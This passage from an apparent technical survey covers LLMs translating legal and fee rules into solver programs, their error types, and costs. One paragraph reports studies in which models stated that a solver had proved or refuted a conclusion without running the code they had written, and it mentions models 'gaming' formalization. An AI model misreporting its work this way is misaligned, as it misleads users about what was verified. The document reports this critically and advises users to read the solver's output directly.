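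Example programs helped a lot with baggage fees, but on the tax questions they lowered three models' scores and left the fourth's almost unchanged. Every question about an airline's fees uses the same policy, so an example can supply much of the translation. That may be why the examples helped there, though the tax questions also share one statute. The tax set has only 35 questions, so its scores are uncertain by about 15 points either way.

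The researchers compared failed programs with correct ones for questions that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had missed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In tax calculations without examples, 52% came from wrongly encoding facts of the case, such as a person's filing status, and 35% from using the wrong rule. Most baggage errors were numerical. Prolog does the arithmetic correctly, so the models must have written the wrong formulas or limits.

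Finding the right rule in a long text is a large part of the difficulty. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file that models could search, but left the reasoning to the models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, while that of Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller open model, fell from 34% to 11%. Some of GPT-5.2's gain may have come from Python, which the models could also use for calculations. GPT-5.2 had its reasoning turned off, so the tools might help it less with reasoning set higher.

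### Right answers to the wrong problem

An exact solver guarantees only that its answer follows from the translation. Suppose p is the only given fact in the six-letter example, and a model translates r ∧ s → t as r ∨ s → t, where ∨ means "or". The solver derives r, then t, then u, and returns a valid proof of u from the translated rules. But u does not follow from the original rules, because t requires s, and s requires q. If q were also given, both versions would produce the same letters, so a test that always included both facts would miss the error.

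*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this kind of mistake among translation errors, along with adding or dropping "not", confusing "some" with "all", and inventing a premise. A solver may accept any of these without reporting an error. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore distinguishes translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The user can at least see when a program fails to run. In DeonticBench, wrong answers accounted for more errors than programs that would not run, and many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran normally.

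Models may also misreport what a solver found. In a test on legal texts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found models reporting that a conclusion followed from the text, or contradicted it, without running the code they had written. When the researchers ran the code, the solver found neither. Users can avoid this problem by reading the solver's output directly instead of relying on the model's account of it. They can also test the translated rules on small cases with known answers. For instance, removing q from the six-letter example would expose the mistaken "or".

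### Cost and choice of method

Calling a model at every step usually takes the most computation. Katz and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to explore every state in their 502 Blocksworld problems would have taken about two weeks and cost over $1,000. The slowest of their generated programs took less than ten seconds. At depth five, LAMBADA needed about a twelfth as many model calls as Selection-Inference, but still many more than the single call a chain of thought needs. Searching a statute can also use many tokens. In tests by Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, one open model averaged 401,000 tokens per question with one of the search tools.

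For a short derivation from clearly stated rules, a current reasoning model is simpler to use than a solver and about as accurate. A solver is more useful when the derivation is long and the problem is easy to formalize. Guo and colleagues argue that a solver becomes necessary beyond a certain depth. Direct reasoning may be better when a rule calls for judgement, as in immigration appeals. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on those when it answered directly than when it wrote Prolog, although the hard set had only 28 cases.

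When the same rules apply to thousands of cases, as with a refund policy, it makes sense to have a model translate them once and a person check the result. The program can then apply the rules exactly every time. A model would still have to translate the facts of each new case, and that step was the most common source of error in DeonticBench's hardest tax calculations.
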